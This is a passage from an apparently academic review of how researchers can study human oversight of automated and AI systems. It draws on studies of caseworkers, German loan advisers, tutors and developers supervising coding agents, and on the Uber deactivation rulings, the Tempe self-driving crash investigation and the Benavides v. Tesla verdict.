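Applied to AI oversight, her theory predicts that offices will copy policies from consultants and from one another, and that judges or regulators will later treat such a policy as evidence of effective oversight. Researchers can test the first prediction by comparing the wording of policies from many offices. To test the second, they would have to follow rulings over several years and record whether each judge asked what the overseers actually did. Article 14 of the AI Act carries this risk because the phrase "effectively overseen" leaves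 organisations as much room for interpretation as the early civil rights laws did.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described front-line staff such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have considerable discretion but too many cases, too little time and unclear goals. They cope by simplifying their work and rationing their attention, and the public experiences these routines as the policy itself.

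Lipsky's account suggests that the caseworker will check some scores and accept others unchecked. She may read the whole file when a family has children and rely on the score for everyone else, while a colleague under the same policy checks only large claims. If all caseworkers checked the same files in the same way, Lipsky's account would explain little about the office.

These ideas can lead to different remedies for the same missed errors. Regular re-review may help if managers never look at results, but if caseworkers are rationing their time, re-review without a lighter caseload may only lead them to hide their shortcuts.

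### Ontario Works: changing the data to change the result

In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), the Canadian legal scholar Jennifer Raso drew on interviews with front-line staff at Ontario Works, a social assistance programme that had introduced new case management software in 2014. The software took over many steps of a decision, but caseworkers learned to manipulate it to reach the result they considered right.

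This finding complicates any study of override rates. If a caseworker keeps changing how she enters a claimant's circumstances until the system produces the payment she wants, the log shows that she accepted the output. A researcher who had only the log could find an override rate of zero and conclude that nobody intervened, even in an office where staff regularly determine the outcome.

The workaround also raises a legal question, because Article 14 refers to overseers who disregard, override or reverse an output, and on a literal reading a caseworker who changes the input does none of these. A lawyer could treat her conduct as oversight in substance, as a sign that the official override does not work, or as a breach of her duty to record facts accurately. Raso's interviews reveal these possibilities, but they do not show how often staff used such methods or whether the resulting decisions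 were correct.

### A model of German consumer lending

Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin studied the whole process of deciding on German consumer loans, instead of starting with one overseer. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) covers loans of up to about €1 million. It combines law and social science with architectural modelling, a computer science technique for representing a complex system as a set of connected parts.

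They adapted a method called ARBITER, which aims to help lawyers and computer scientists work from the same picture of a system. The researchers divided the lending process into basic blocks, including people, tasks and software, and arranged them by function and by organisation. They then mapped how the blocks depended on one another, and refined the model in three rounds:

1. **Desk research.** Web searches and academic literature produced a simple model of the main actors, such as the consumer and the banker, and their relationship.
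2. **A roundtable.** Thirteen experts from banks, credit agencies, research, consumer advocacy and other non-governmental organisations discussed the process. The researchers took anonymised notes and coded them, which means labelling passages by theme. They added front-desk advisers, risk analysts, management and auditors to the model.
3. **Interviews.** The researchers held 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers and representatives of SCHUFA and of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. The team coded the transcripts and used them to fill gaps and correct assumptions.

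After the second and third rounds, the researchers also worked through a checklist of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal influences, to identify what affects the people in the process as well as who those people are.

The model helped the researchers see that lending involved several linked processes, each with its own people. They had initially expected to find a particular person responding to a particular recommendation. Instead, managers set the lending rules, IT staff put them into software, a credit agency calculates a score, and the applicant enters the financial details. An adviser may see only the result of these steps.

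#### Green, yellow and red

The bank's software combines its own information about the applicant with the outside credit score and shows the adviser a coloured light. Green means she should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, in which case the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

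Züger and colleagues describe the yellow light as a useful way for a system to refer uncertain cases to a human. Resilience, in which a person takes over when a system fails, is the closest match among the nine human roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish. Because a yellow light is not a failure, Züger and colleagues propose extending this role to cases that a system hands over by design.

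Staff could also depart from the recommendation or bypass the system. One adviser described a couple living on a severance payment that would easily cover the ten months until the husband's pension began, but the system would treat him as having no income. In another case, a bank manually handled a home loan for parents on parental leave. Züger and colleagues propose a new "special case handling" role for people who recognise that a case does not fit the system and find another way to decide it. They distinguish this from the manipulation that Raso described because the German staff had their employer's permission to use their own judgement.

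The discretion that rescued the couple could also harm applicants. One adviser recalled colleagues who refused business from a sector because an earlier customer in it had defaulted. A financial researcher reported hearing a lender's representative say that the bank would reject a loan if an employee had a bad feeling about it, even when everything looked good.

The study identified seven influences on advisers and analysts and seven related to technology. For example, an adviser whose bonus depends on the volume of loans may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. If the bank punishes individual mistakes severely, an adviser may hesitate to depart from the system's recommendation. Some staff who worked closely with the system called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Other staff overestimated what it could do. An overseer who misunderstands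 the system may look for the wrong errors, for instance because she thinks it learned from past loans when it only applies the bank's instructions.

The fixed rules also limit what the study can show about the AI Act. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, but the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by humans. Some of the banks' systems may therefore fall outside the Act. The bank staff's experience is still relevant to the GDPR, because Article 22 can apply to systems that don't use AI.

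#### Do people make the decisions?

An expert in credit risk management told the researchers that the system's rating was one factor but that "people make the decisions". Interviews cannot establish whether this is true for most applicants. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, and its staff respond as follows:

| Light | Applications | Decisions that depart from the light |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6,000 | 60 rejected |
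| Red | 3,000 | 30 approved |
| Yellow | 1,000 | No clear recommendation; analysts decide all 1,000 |

People depart from the recommendation, or decide without one, in 1,090 cases (about 11 per cent). A risk analyst in this bank could truthfully say that people make the decisions, because she sees only files with a yellow light. But the bank refuses 99 per cent of applicants with a red light. A court asking whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, as in SCHUFA, would want that figure as well as the analyst's account.

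Logs could supply this information, but they would also be incomplete. If an adviser bypasses the system for the couple with the severance payment, the system issues no recommendation, so the logs show no override. A researcher would have to compare the number of loans granted with the number of recommendations issued, then ask staff about the difference.

The choice of interviewees also matters. The ten people from lenders included managers, auditors and IT staff, so not all ten can have spent their days responding to the lights. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their German-language practice report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, that a limited number of interviews captures only a small part of the industry and that practices elsewhere may differ.

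Züger and colleagues conclude that human knowledge remains indispensable in lending, especially for unusual cases. Their examples make this plausible, but a fair test would also count the good applicants whom staff refused on instinct. The researchers recommend comparing partial human oversight with full automation and other designs, but they did not make that comparison in their study.

The project has since moved on to content moderation and aviation. According to HIIG's *Human in the Loop?*, the content moderation study combined fieldwork in early 2025 with expert workshops to draw up a code of conduct for decisions shared between people and machines. The code offers recommendations but does not measure how moderators perform. The aviation study examines whether cockpit procedures preserve human control in practice, with fieldwork scheduled for the second half of 2025. Moderators and pilots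 often have much less time than a risk analyst, so studying them should help show which influences found in lending are specific to banks.

### When overseers do the system's job again

Unlike the bank employees, who described a role they already knew, the participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) took on an oversight role for the first time while researchers watched. The researchers divided six computer scientists and six psychologists, all with grading experience, into four groups, and each group attended two two-hour workshops.

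In the first workshop, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer to confirm that the marks were valid and identify possible errors. Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, and others felt the AI had only given them extra work.

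The participants then considered checking only some answers. They could look at unusual answers and extreme marks, where they expected the system to make more mistakes, or at students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check. Even this short exercise showed the rationing of attention that Lipsky describes. The choice affects students, because an overseer who picks entertaining answers may miss an unjust result that checking narrow failures might have caught.

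In the second workshop, the groups designed paper versions of a better interface. All of them added ways to sort or group answers. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because they wanted overseers to stop marking everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. The two psychology groups gave the AI a human-like or animal appearance. The researchers warn that treating the AI as a colleague may satisfy a wish for company but also increase bias.

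Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with SMART, a model from organisational psychology. It holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery, gives people autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Mastery means understanding the task and knowing how well one is doing it. From this they drew up a list of twelve points for designers to consider, such as how overseers will see the effect of their interventions and how the screen will distinguish their responsibilities from the AI's.

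Some of these proposals could create legal difficulties. An interface without individual accept buttons may help an overseer find patterns of error across hundreds of tests, which could reduce risk as Article 14 intends. But to avoid the UK and Californian restrictions on automated decisions, an organisation must have a person take a real part in each decision, and checking a sample does not provide that involvement in the decisions left unchecked. A designer therefore needs to know which duty the interface is meant to fulfil.

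The researchers did not measure how many wrong marks the participants found, and nobody built and tested the paper interfaces. The time limit made it nearly impossible to check every answer properly, which contributed to the frustration. The twelve points are best read as suggestions for later experiments.

### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

A workshop is too short to show how people feel about oversight once it becomes routine. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. They used action research, in which researchers study a practical problem with the people involved, change something and examine what happens.

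The course gave 159 students an AI assistant that helped them with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher attended twelve weekly staff meetings. The team also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They were troubled by the repetition, the lack of contact with students and, above all, not knowing whether their comments made any difference. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the comments before letting the comments affect the assistant.

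In week 9, the researchers made six changes to address these problems.

| Change | What it did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer Sharing | Let tutors show a conversation to colleagues | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback Inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
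| Save-For-Later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Less need than expected; one tutor used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to a student | More direct intervention, but little connection because students could not reply |
| AI Behaviour Change | Revised the assistant's instructions in line with tutors' earlier comments | Clearer purpose, but one revision did not remove doubts about impact |

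On the questionnaires, all but one tutor reported greater mastery after the changes, and the other reported no change. But all but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, although they had praised Peer Sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that Peer Sharing may have made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. The researchers might have judged the feature a failure from the questionnaires alone, or missed the lower ratings if they had relied only on the workshops.

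One tutor also noticed that they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen could reveal such contradictions but could not settle how the assistant ought to behave. Somebody in the organisation has to set that standard before a researcher can calculate how many errors the overseers catch, or an employer can fairly blame them for missing any.

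The study also shows that people can have a duty to monitor a system without much power to intervene. The tutors could write as many comments as they liked, but these changed the assistant only once, so the tutors had little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The tutors' own accounts show how little their comments affected the assistant, whereas a log of the comments would make the oversight look active.

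The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the new features from those of experience or the approaching end of term. The tutors had used the features for only about three weeks. The study also did not test whether more satisfied tutors noticed more of the assistant's mistakes. Its strongest evidence is about how the work felt and why. That evidence is relevant to the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but it does not show that oversight was effective.

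### Developers who supervise software agents

A tutor can read a whole conversation before judging it. It is harder to supervise a software agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs. A mistake in the third action may affect the next thirty, and the final result may still look reasonable.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used such agents at least weekly in their jobs. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight:

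- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete;
- planning the task with the agent and dividing it into small parts;
- watching the agent while it works and stopping it if necessary;
- reviewing and correcting the result.

The developers rarely watched agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. When an agent went wrong, some developers found it easier to stop it and start again than to redirect it.

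The developers put more effort into reviewing results, though how much depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Several developers relied on shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They accepted code because it passed its tests, although code can pass every test and still fail in situations the tests don't cover. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, but both could make the same mistake.

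Shortcuts were particularly risky when developers lacked the knowledge to judge the result. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would record a complete review by an experienced professional, and only the interview shows that the reviewer was poorly placed to recognise a mistake.

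The same problem could arise in the benefits office. Suppose an AI agent collects a claimant's records, calculates her income, requests missing documents and drafts a decision. If it retrieves another person's payslip at the start, every later calculation may be correct and the draft may read well, even though the income figure is wrong. An override rate based only on final decisions would not show whether the caseworker checked the payslip. The researcher would need to know which of the agent's actions the caseworker could see, which she examined, and when she could still have stopped the agent.

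Lauber-Rönsberg reads the AI Act's concept of oversight as covering monitoring and intervention while a system is in use. But the developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues did some of their most careful work before the agent started. Dhanorkar and colleagues show that a study limited to monitoring and review would miss much of what developers do to prevent harm, though they do not propose redefining oversight to include all good software practice. Article 14 would not normally apply to the developers' coding agents, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

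The interviewees were experienced developers, mostly at wealthy technology companies, who gave agents fairly small tasks. Their habits may not carry over to less experienced users or to work with agents that run unsupervised for many hours. The interviews also do not measure how many mistakes developers missed because of the shortcuts.

### Access and confidentiality

Organisations with poor oversight have the most reason to keep researchers out. Dhanorkar and colleagues faced a related problem when non-disclosure agreements and commercial secrecy made developers outside Microsoft, where the researchers worked, reluctant to take part. Twelve of the 17 interviewees were Microsoft employees. Being insiders made the study easier to carry out and colleagues more comfortable sharing details. But Microsoft sells coding agents, and its employees may have been less willing to criticise these tools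 or how their employer uses them. The five developers from other companies reported similar experiences, which is somewhat reassuring, but five people cannot represent the industry.

In the benefits office, researchers would need permission from the management, but caseworkers who know their manager has approved the study may suspect that she will see the results. The researchers should agree in advance that she will receive no individual answers and cannot veto publication. In a German company, the works council, which represents employees, has a legal say over technical systems that can monitor staff, so researchers who want to record screens may need its agreement too.

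Removing names does not always keep participants anonymous. In a team of eight, colleagues may recognise someone from an opinion or a turn of phrase, and a manager may remember who handled an unusual claim. Researchers can change minor details, combine similar accounts or leave out revealing quotations, but each step makes it harder for readers to check the findings.

The people affected by the AI system also have a claim to privacy. In the study of tutors, students learned at the start of the course that tutors would review their conversations, and they could refuse to let researchers use their data. The tutors saw no names. Even so, some tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels before the researchers gave them a Peer Sharing feature. This sharing happened outside the oversight interface, so the interface's logs would not have recorded it.

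Interviewees may also tell legal researchers about conduct that breaks the law. A caseworker might admit, for example, that she signs decisions without opening the files. The researcher can promise not to tell her manager, but cannot always promise that a court will never obtain the recording. Former paramilitaries spoke confidentially to Boston College for its oral history of the Northern Ireland conflict, but from 2011 American courts ordered the college to hand over interviews that British authorities wanted for a criminal investigation. Researchers should explain the limits of confidentiality before an interview starts and avoid collecting identifying details they do not need.

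### When staff know that someone is watching

A caseworker who normally spends ten seconds on a file may spend two minutes on it with a researcher beside her. She may also stop using a shortcut that helps claimants but breaks office rules. Observation can therefore make oversight look more careful than it usually is, or hide the informal practices that make it work.

Researchers often call such reactions the Hawthorne effect, after studies at an American telephone equipment factory in the 1920s and 1930s. But in 2011 the economists Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed data from the factory's lighting experiments and found only subtle signs of the effect.

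A Canadian hospital study by Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) provides better evidence because it electronically recorded when staff used soap and hand sanitiser dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when they could see an auditor as when they could not. Hand washing is a simpler task than reviewing a benefits claim, but the study shows how researchers can use logs to measure the effect of an observer.

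Faas and colleagues took several precautions in their study of tutors. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course. One researcher attended the weekly meetings and took notes, but did not join in or record the discussions, so that the tutors could talk naturally. This probably made the conversations more open, but nobody can check the notes against a recording. The repeated questionnaires and workshops may themselves have influenced the tutors, since regularly answering questions about the meaning of their work may lead people to think about it more critically.

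Interviewers can reduce the temptation to give an official answer by asking about particular cases. A caseworker who is asked "How do you use the score?" may describe the policy, but one who is asked "What did you do with the last high score you received?" has to describe an event, which the researcher may be able to compare with the file. It also helps to ask several people about the same event, especially if they have different reasons to defend what happened.

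A longer stay gives staff time to get used to the researcher, who can check whether they have by looking at logs of the time spent on each file. Suppose a caseworker spends a median of 15 seconds on a file in the month before the researcher arrives, 50 seconds in the first week of observation, 18 seconds in the sixth, and 15 seconds after the researcher leaves. Notes from the sixth week would be a much better guide to her ordinary work than notes from the first. If her times had stayed near 50 seconds until the researcher left and then fallen, the researcher would have learned how she reviews files when someone is watching, and that she can review them more slowly than she usually does.

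## Court cases and accident investigations

An organisation can refuse a researcher more easily than a court or an accident investigator. Courts can compel documents and testimony, as in the Cigna lawsuit, and accident investigators can examine the machine, the video and the phone records soon after a failure. Their files can show how an organisation arranged oversight when it did not expect outsiders to look. But courts and investigators collect evidence to settle a dispute or explain one accident, so a researcher has to work out how far it applies to oversight in general.

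### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, and they lost much of their income. The drivers asked for information about these decisions. Under the GDPR, a person can demand an explanation of the logic behind a significant decision if it was solely automated. The dispute therefore depended on what Uber's staff had done before the accounts were deactivated.

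Uber argued that software only raised the suspicion. A specialised team then investigated the facts using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary by a foundation that tracks employment law, adds that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam district court accepted that humans had made the decisions.

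The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this finding on 4 April 2023. It held that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers Fountain Court Chambers. The reviewers worked in Kraków, far from the drivers, and Uber could give no examples of its staff contacting drivers before deactivation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber also had not properly explained the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge.

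Both courts heard much the same description of the process. The district court accepted it as sufficient, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the reviews had substance. The appeal court found that Uber, which held the relevant information, had failed to show that the reviewers did much more than confirm what the software had flagged. It did not find that they never opened a file, so citing the ruling as proof of rubber-stamping would overstate it.

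The ruling is more useful as a guide to what data to collect. For each deactivation, a researcher would want to know who the reviewers were, what training they had, which records they opened and whether the driver could respond to the accusation. She would also need the share of flagged drivers whom reviewers cleared. If reviewers cleared 40 of every 100 after reading the trip records, it would be hard to call their work symbolic. The rule that two people must agree is weaker evidence, because both may see the same fraud signal first and make the same mistake.

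The court decided a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary says the drivers in that case asked for information about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The district court had found in 2021 that Ola made some deductions from drivers' earnings with no human intervention. Uber's case was harder because people did take part, and the judges had to decide whether that involvement mattered.

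The rulings mainly concerned the right to information, but the finding that decisions were automated matters beyond that right. Metikoš (2023), a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, describes Article 22 as a prohibition on fully automated decisions in an annotation of the rulings. On that reading, a company that cannot prove human involvement may have to defend the decision itself as well as explain it.

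Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority says that Uber automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud and that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings (Reuters, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. The fine covers practices that the four-driver case did not examine, so it does not confirm what happened in Kraków.

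### The operator's attention in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the human operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* in 2019. It reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's sensor data, cameras, phone records, interviews and tests at the site. Readers can use the report to compare the machine's behaviour with its overseer's.

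| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | – | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Changes the classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", losing her earlier path each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an imminent collision and begins a one-second delay without an alert | Looking down |
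| About 1 second | Delay continues | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over steering at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the vehicle brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to intervene meanwhile, but the system did not alert her when the delay started.

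The camera facing her showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. Records the police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported events to Uber, but the tablet's data showed that it had displayed nothing that needed a response and that she had not touched it for more than 19 minutes. An interview alone would have given a misleading explanation of why she missed the pedestrian.

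The recordings also had gaps. The camera could not see the phone, and the streaming record shows that a programme was playing but not whether anyone was watching it. Her lawyers later argued that she had been listening to the show while checking work messages on another phone. In both accounts she was looking away from the road, but her lawyers' account would raise different questions about what Uber expected its operators to do while supervising.

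The forward-facing video also understates how far the operator could have seen. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators returned to the site at the same hour and found that people could see much further. In a police test, an officer driving slowly spotted a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. Allowing for the curve in the road and the vehicle's braking ability, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin an effective response.

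#### The organisation around her

About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events, and Uber decided that the new tablet made recording them simple enough for the driver to do alone. The change let the company run more vehicles with the same staff, but it removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or told the driver to put her phone away.

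Uber had installed the camera that later revealed the operator's glances, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance reward in late 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but neither the completed trips nor the reward criteria measured whether she watched the road.

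The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, because the car's radar and the company's could interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, the standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a commercial interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard vehicle either avoided a crash dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, which gives Volvo's result some independent support.

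The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less carefully than the task requires, often because the system has worked well before. The NTSB also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing causes.

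Complacency is a plausible explanation, given decades of research on monitoring and the operator's many uneventful trips, but the evidence that she herself grew complacent is weaker. She had put the phone in place before she left the garage, and the investigators called an earlier glance of 26.5 seconds "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". To tell whether she gradually grew complacent or had never followed the rule, someone would have to compare video from her first trips alone with video from her later ones.

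#### The prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

The investigators expressly did not assign fault, but prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard human factors experts explain how Uber's arrangements might have affected her attention, or decided whether her conduct had caused the death in the legal sense.

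In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person absorbs responsibility and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

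The outcome in Tempe fits part of this idea. Prosecutors charged only the operator, although the accident investigators had also traced the crash to her employer's decisions. She had no control over the silent delay, the disabled brakes or the loss of her colleague. But she could have braked or steered at any point in the drive, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so. She therefore had more control than Elish's concept assumes, though Uber had made it harder for her to stay attentive enough to use it.

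A simulator experiment could separate these two possibilities. Researchers could ask trained operators to supervise the same route for 40 minutes, some alone and others in pairs, and then have a pedestrian cross. If most of the lone operators missed the pedestrian even without a phone, blaming an individual for inattention would seem much less fair. If nearly all noticed her, the operator's choice to use a phone would explain more of the crash, and Uber's main failing would be that it did not detect or prevent it.

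### A jury divides the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the overseer in Tempe, who was an employee, the overseer in *Benavides v. Tesla* was a customer. George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. According to Claims Journal (2026), he bent to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

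No one disputed that McGee had been inattentive. The jury in Miami had to decide whether Tesla was also responsible, either because Autopilot's design was defective or because the company had not warned drivers adequately. The plaintiffs called Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with autonomous systems. She testified about whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive and to stop them using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. At the time, the car checked attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which does not show where the driver is looking.

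McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla replied that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that no car available at the time could have prevented the crash. Tesla's argument was about the final seconds before the crash, while the human factors evidence also dealt with why a driver might look away.

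Marketing was relevant because it can shape what overseers believe about their role. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The video can show what Tesla told the public, but to establish that it influenced McGee, the plaintiffs needed evidence about what he had seen and believed. McGee's own testimony was open to question because he had an obvious reason to share the blame with Tesla.

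#### What experts can contribute

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods properly. Human factors researchers can usually meet this test when they explain a general pattern, such as the decline of attention during long periods of monitoring. Showing that the pattern explains one person's behaviour is harder. In a 2014 article, the legal scholars David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin called this the problem of reasoning from group to individual.

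For example, an experiment might find that 30 per cent of drivers look away for more than five seconds with one monitoring system and 10 per cent with another. The first system's design then appears to account for about two thirds of the cases in its group. This supports a claim that the design was unsafe, but nobody can tell from the figures whether a particular driver would have looked away anyway. Courts also need evidence about the individual, such as logs, earlier trips or testimony.

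Each side also chooses and pays its own experts. Researchers using their reports should read both sides' evidence and the cross-examination, which may expose an assumption that a report leaves unclear. The parties can dispute the data too. According to the Washington Post, Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The power to compel evidence is less useful when the other side cannot check whether a company has handed over everything.

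#### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for the total of $243 million reported in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The defence law firm WSHB describes the verdict, delivered on 1 August 2025, as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

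The 33 per cent figure is a judgement about responsibility. It does not mean that a better design would have prevented a third of similar crashes, or that Autopilot increased McGee's risk by a third. Another jury could hear the same evidence, accept the same facts and choose 20 or 50 per cent. Researchers can more safely rely on the documents and testimony behind the verdict than on the number.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, and other organisations urged the court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber argues that the law should not impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A separate brief, described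 in WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), challenges only the punitive damages, on the ground that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify them. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

If Tesla wins its appeal because the trial court misapplied the law on punitive damages, the evidence about driver attention will remain just as informative. If the appeal court instead finds that the judge should not have admitted an expert's testimony, researchers will need to re-examine that expert's methods.

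### Different questions, different standards

The four bodies asked different questions, so their findings are not rival answers to whether oversight worked.

| Body | Question | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Were the deactivations solely automated, so that drivers had a right to an explanation? | Civil: Uber had to support its account of human review sufficiently | Uber did not show more than a largely symbolic review |
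| NTSB | What caused the crash, and how can others prevent a similar one? | No legal standard of proof; the board determines the probable cause | Operator's inattention, with Uber's failings among the contributing causes |
| Arizona criminal court | Did the operator commit a crime? | Proof beyond reasonable doubt at a trial | Guilty plea to endangerment, so no trial |
| Miami jury | Was Tesla liable, and for what share? | More likely than not; clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages | Tesla 33 per cent responsible |

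An accident-style investigation, a civil court and a prosecutor could reach different conclusions about the same mistake and all be right. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office accepts a wrong fraud score after four seconds and a family loses its income. The investigation might identify her inattention and the office's caseload as causes. The court might hold the office liable because the caseload made such a mistake likely. The prosecutor might still have too little evidence to charge anyone.

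US law also bars the use of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages arising from the accident. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, and Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were all formal parties to the Tempe investigation. Their cooperation gave investigators data that outsiders could not have obtained, but it also meant that some of the most important evidence came from organisations with an interest in the outcome.

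### Why cases cannot show how common failure is

Courts and investigators usually examine oversight only after it has caused harm or a dispute. Imagine 10,000 caseworkers, of whom 9,000 read their files properly and 1,000 sign without reading. In one year, 0.2 per cent of the careful caseworkers and 5 per cent of the careless ones end up in a court case:

careful: 9,000 × 0.002 = 18

careless: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

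Careless caseworkers make up only 10 per cent of the workforce but account for 50 of the 68 cases, or 74 per cent. A legal scholar who read every judgment could therefore greatly overestimate how often caseworkers neglect their files.

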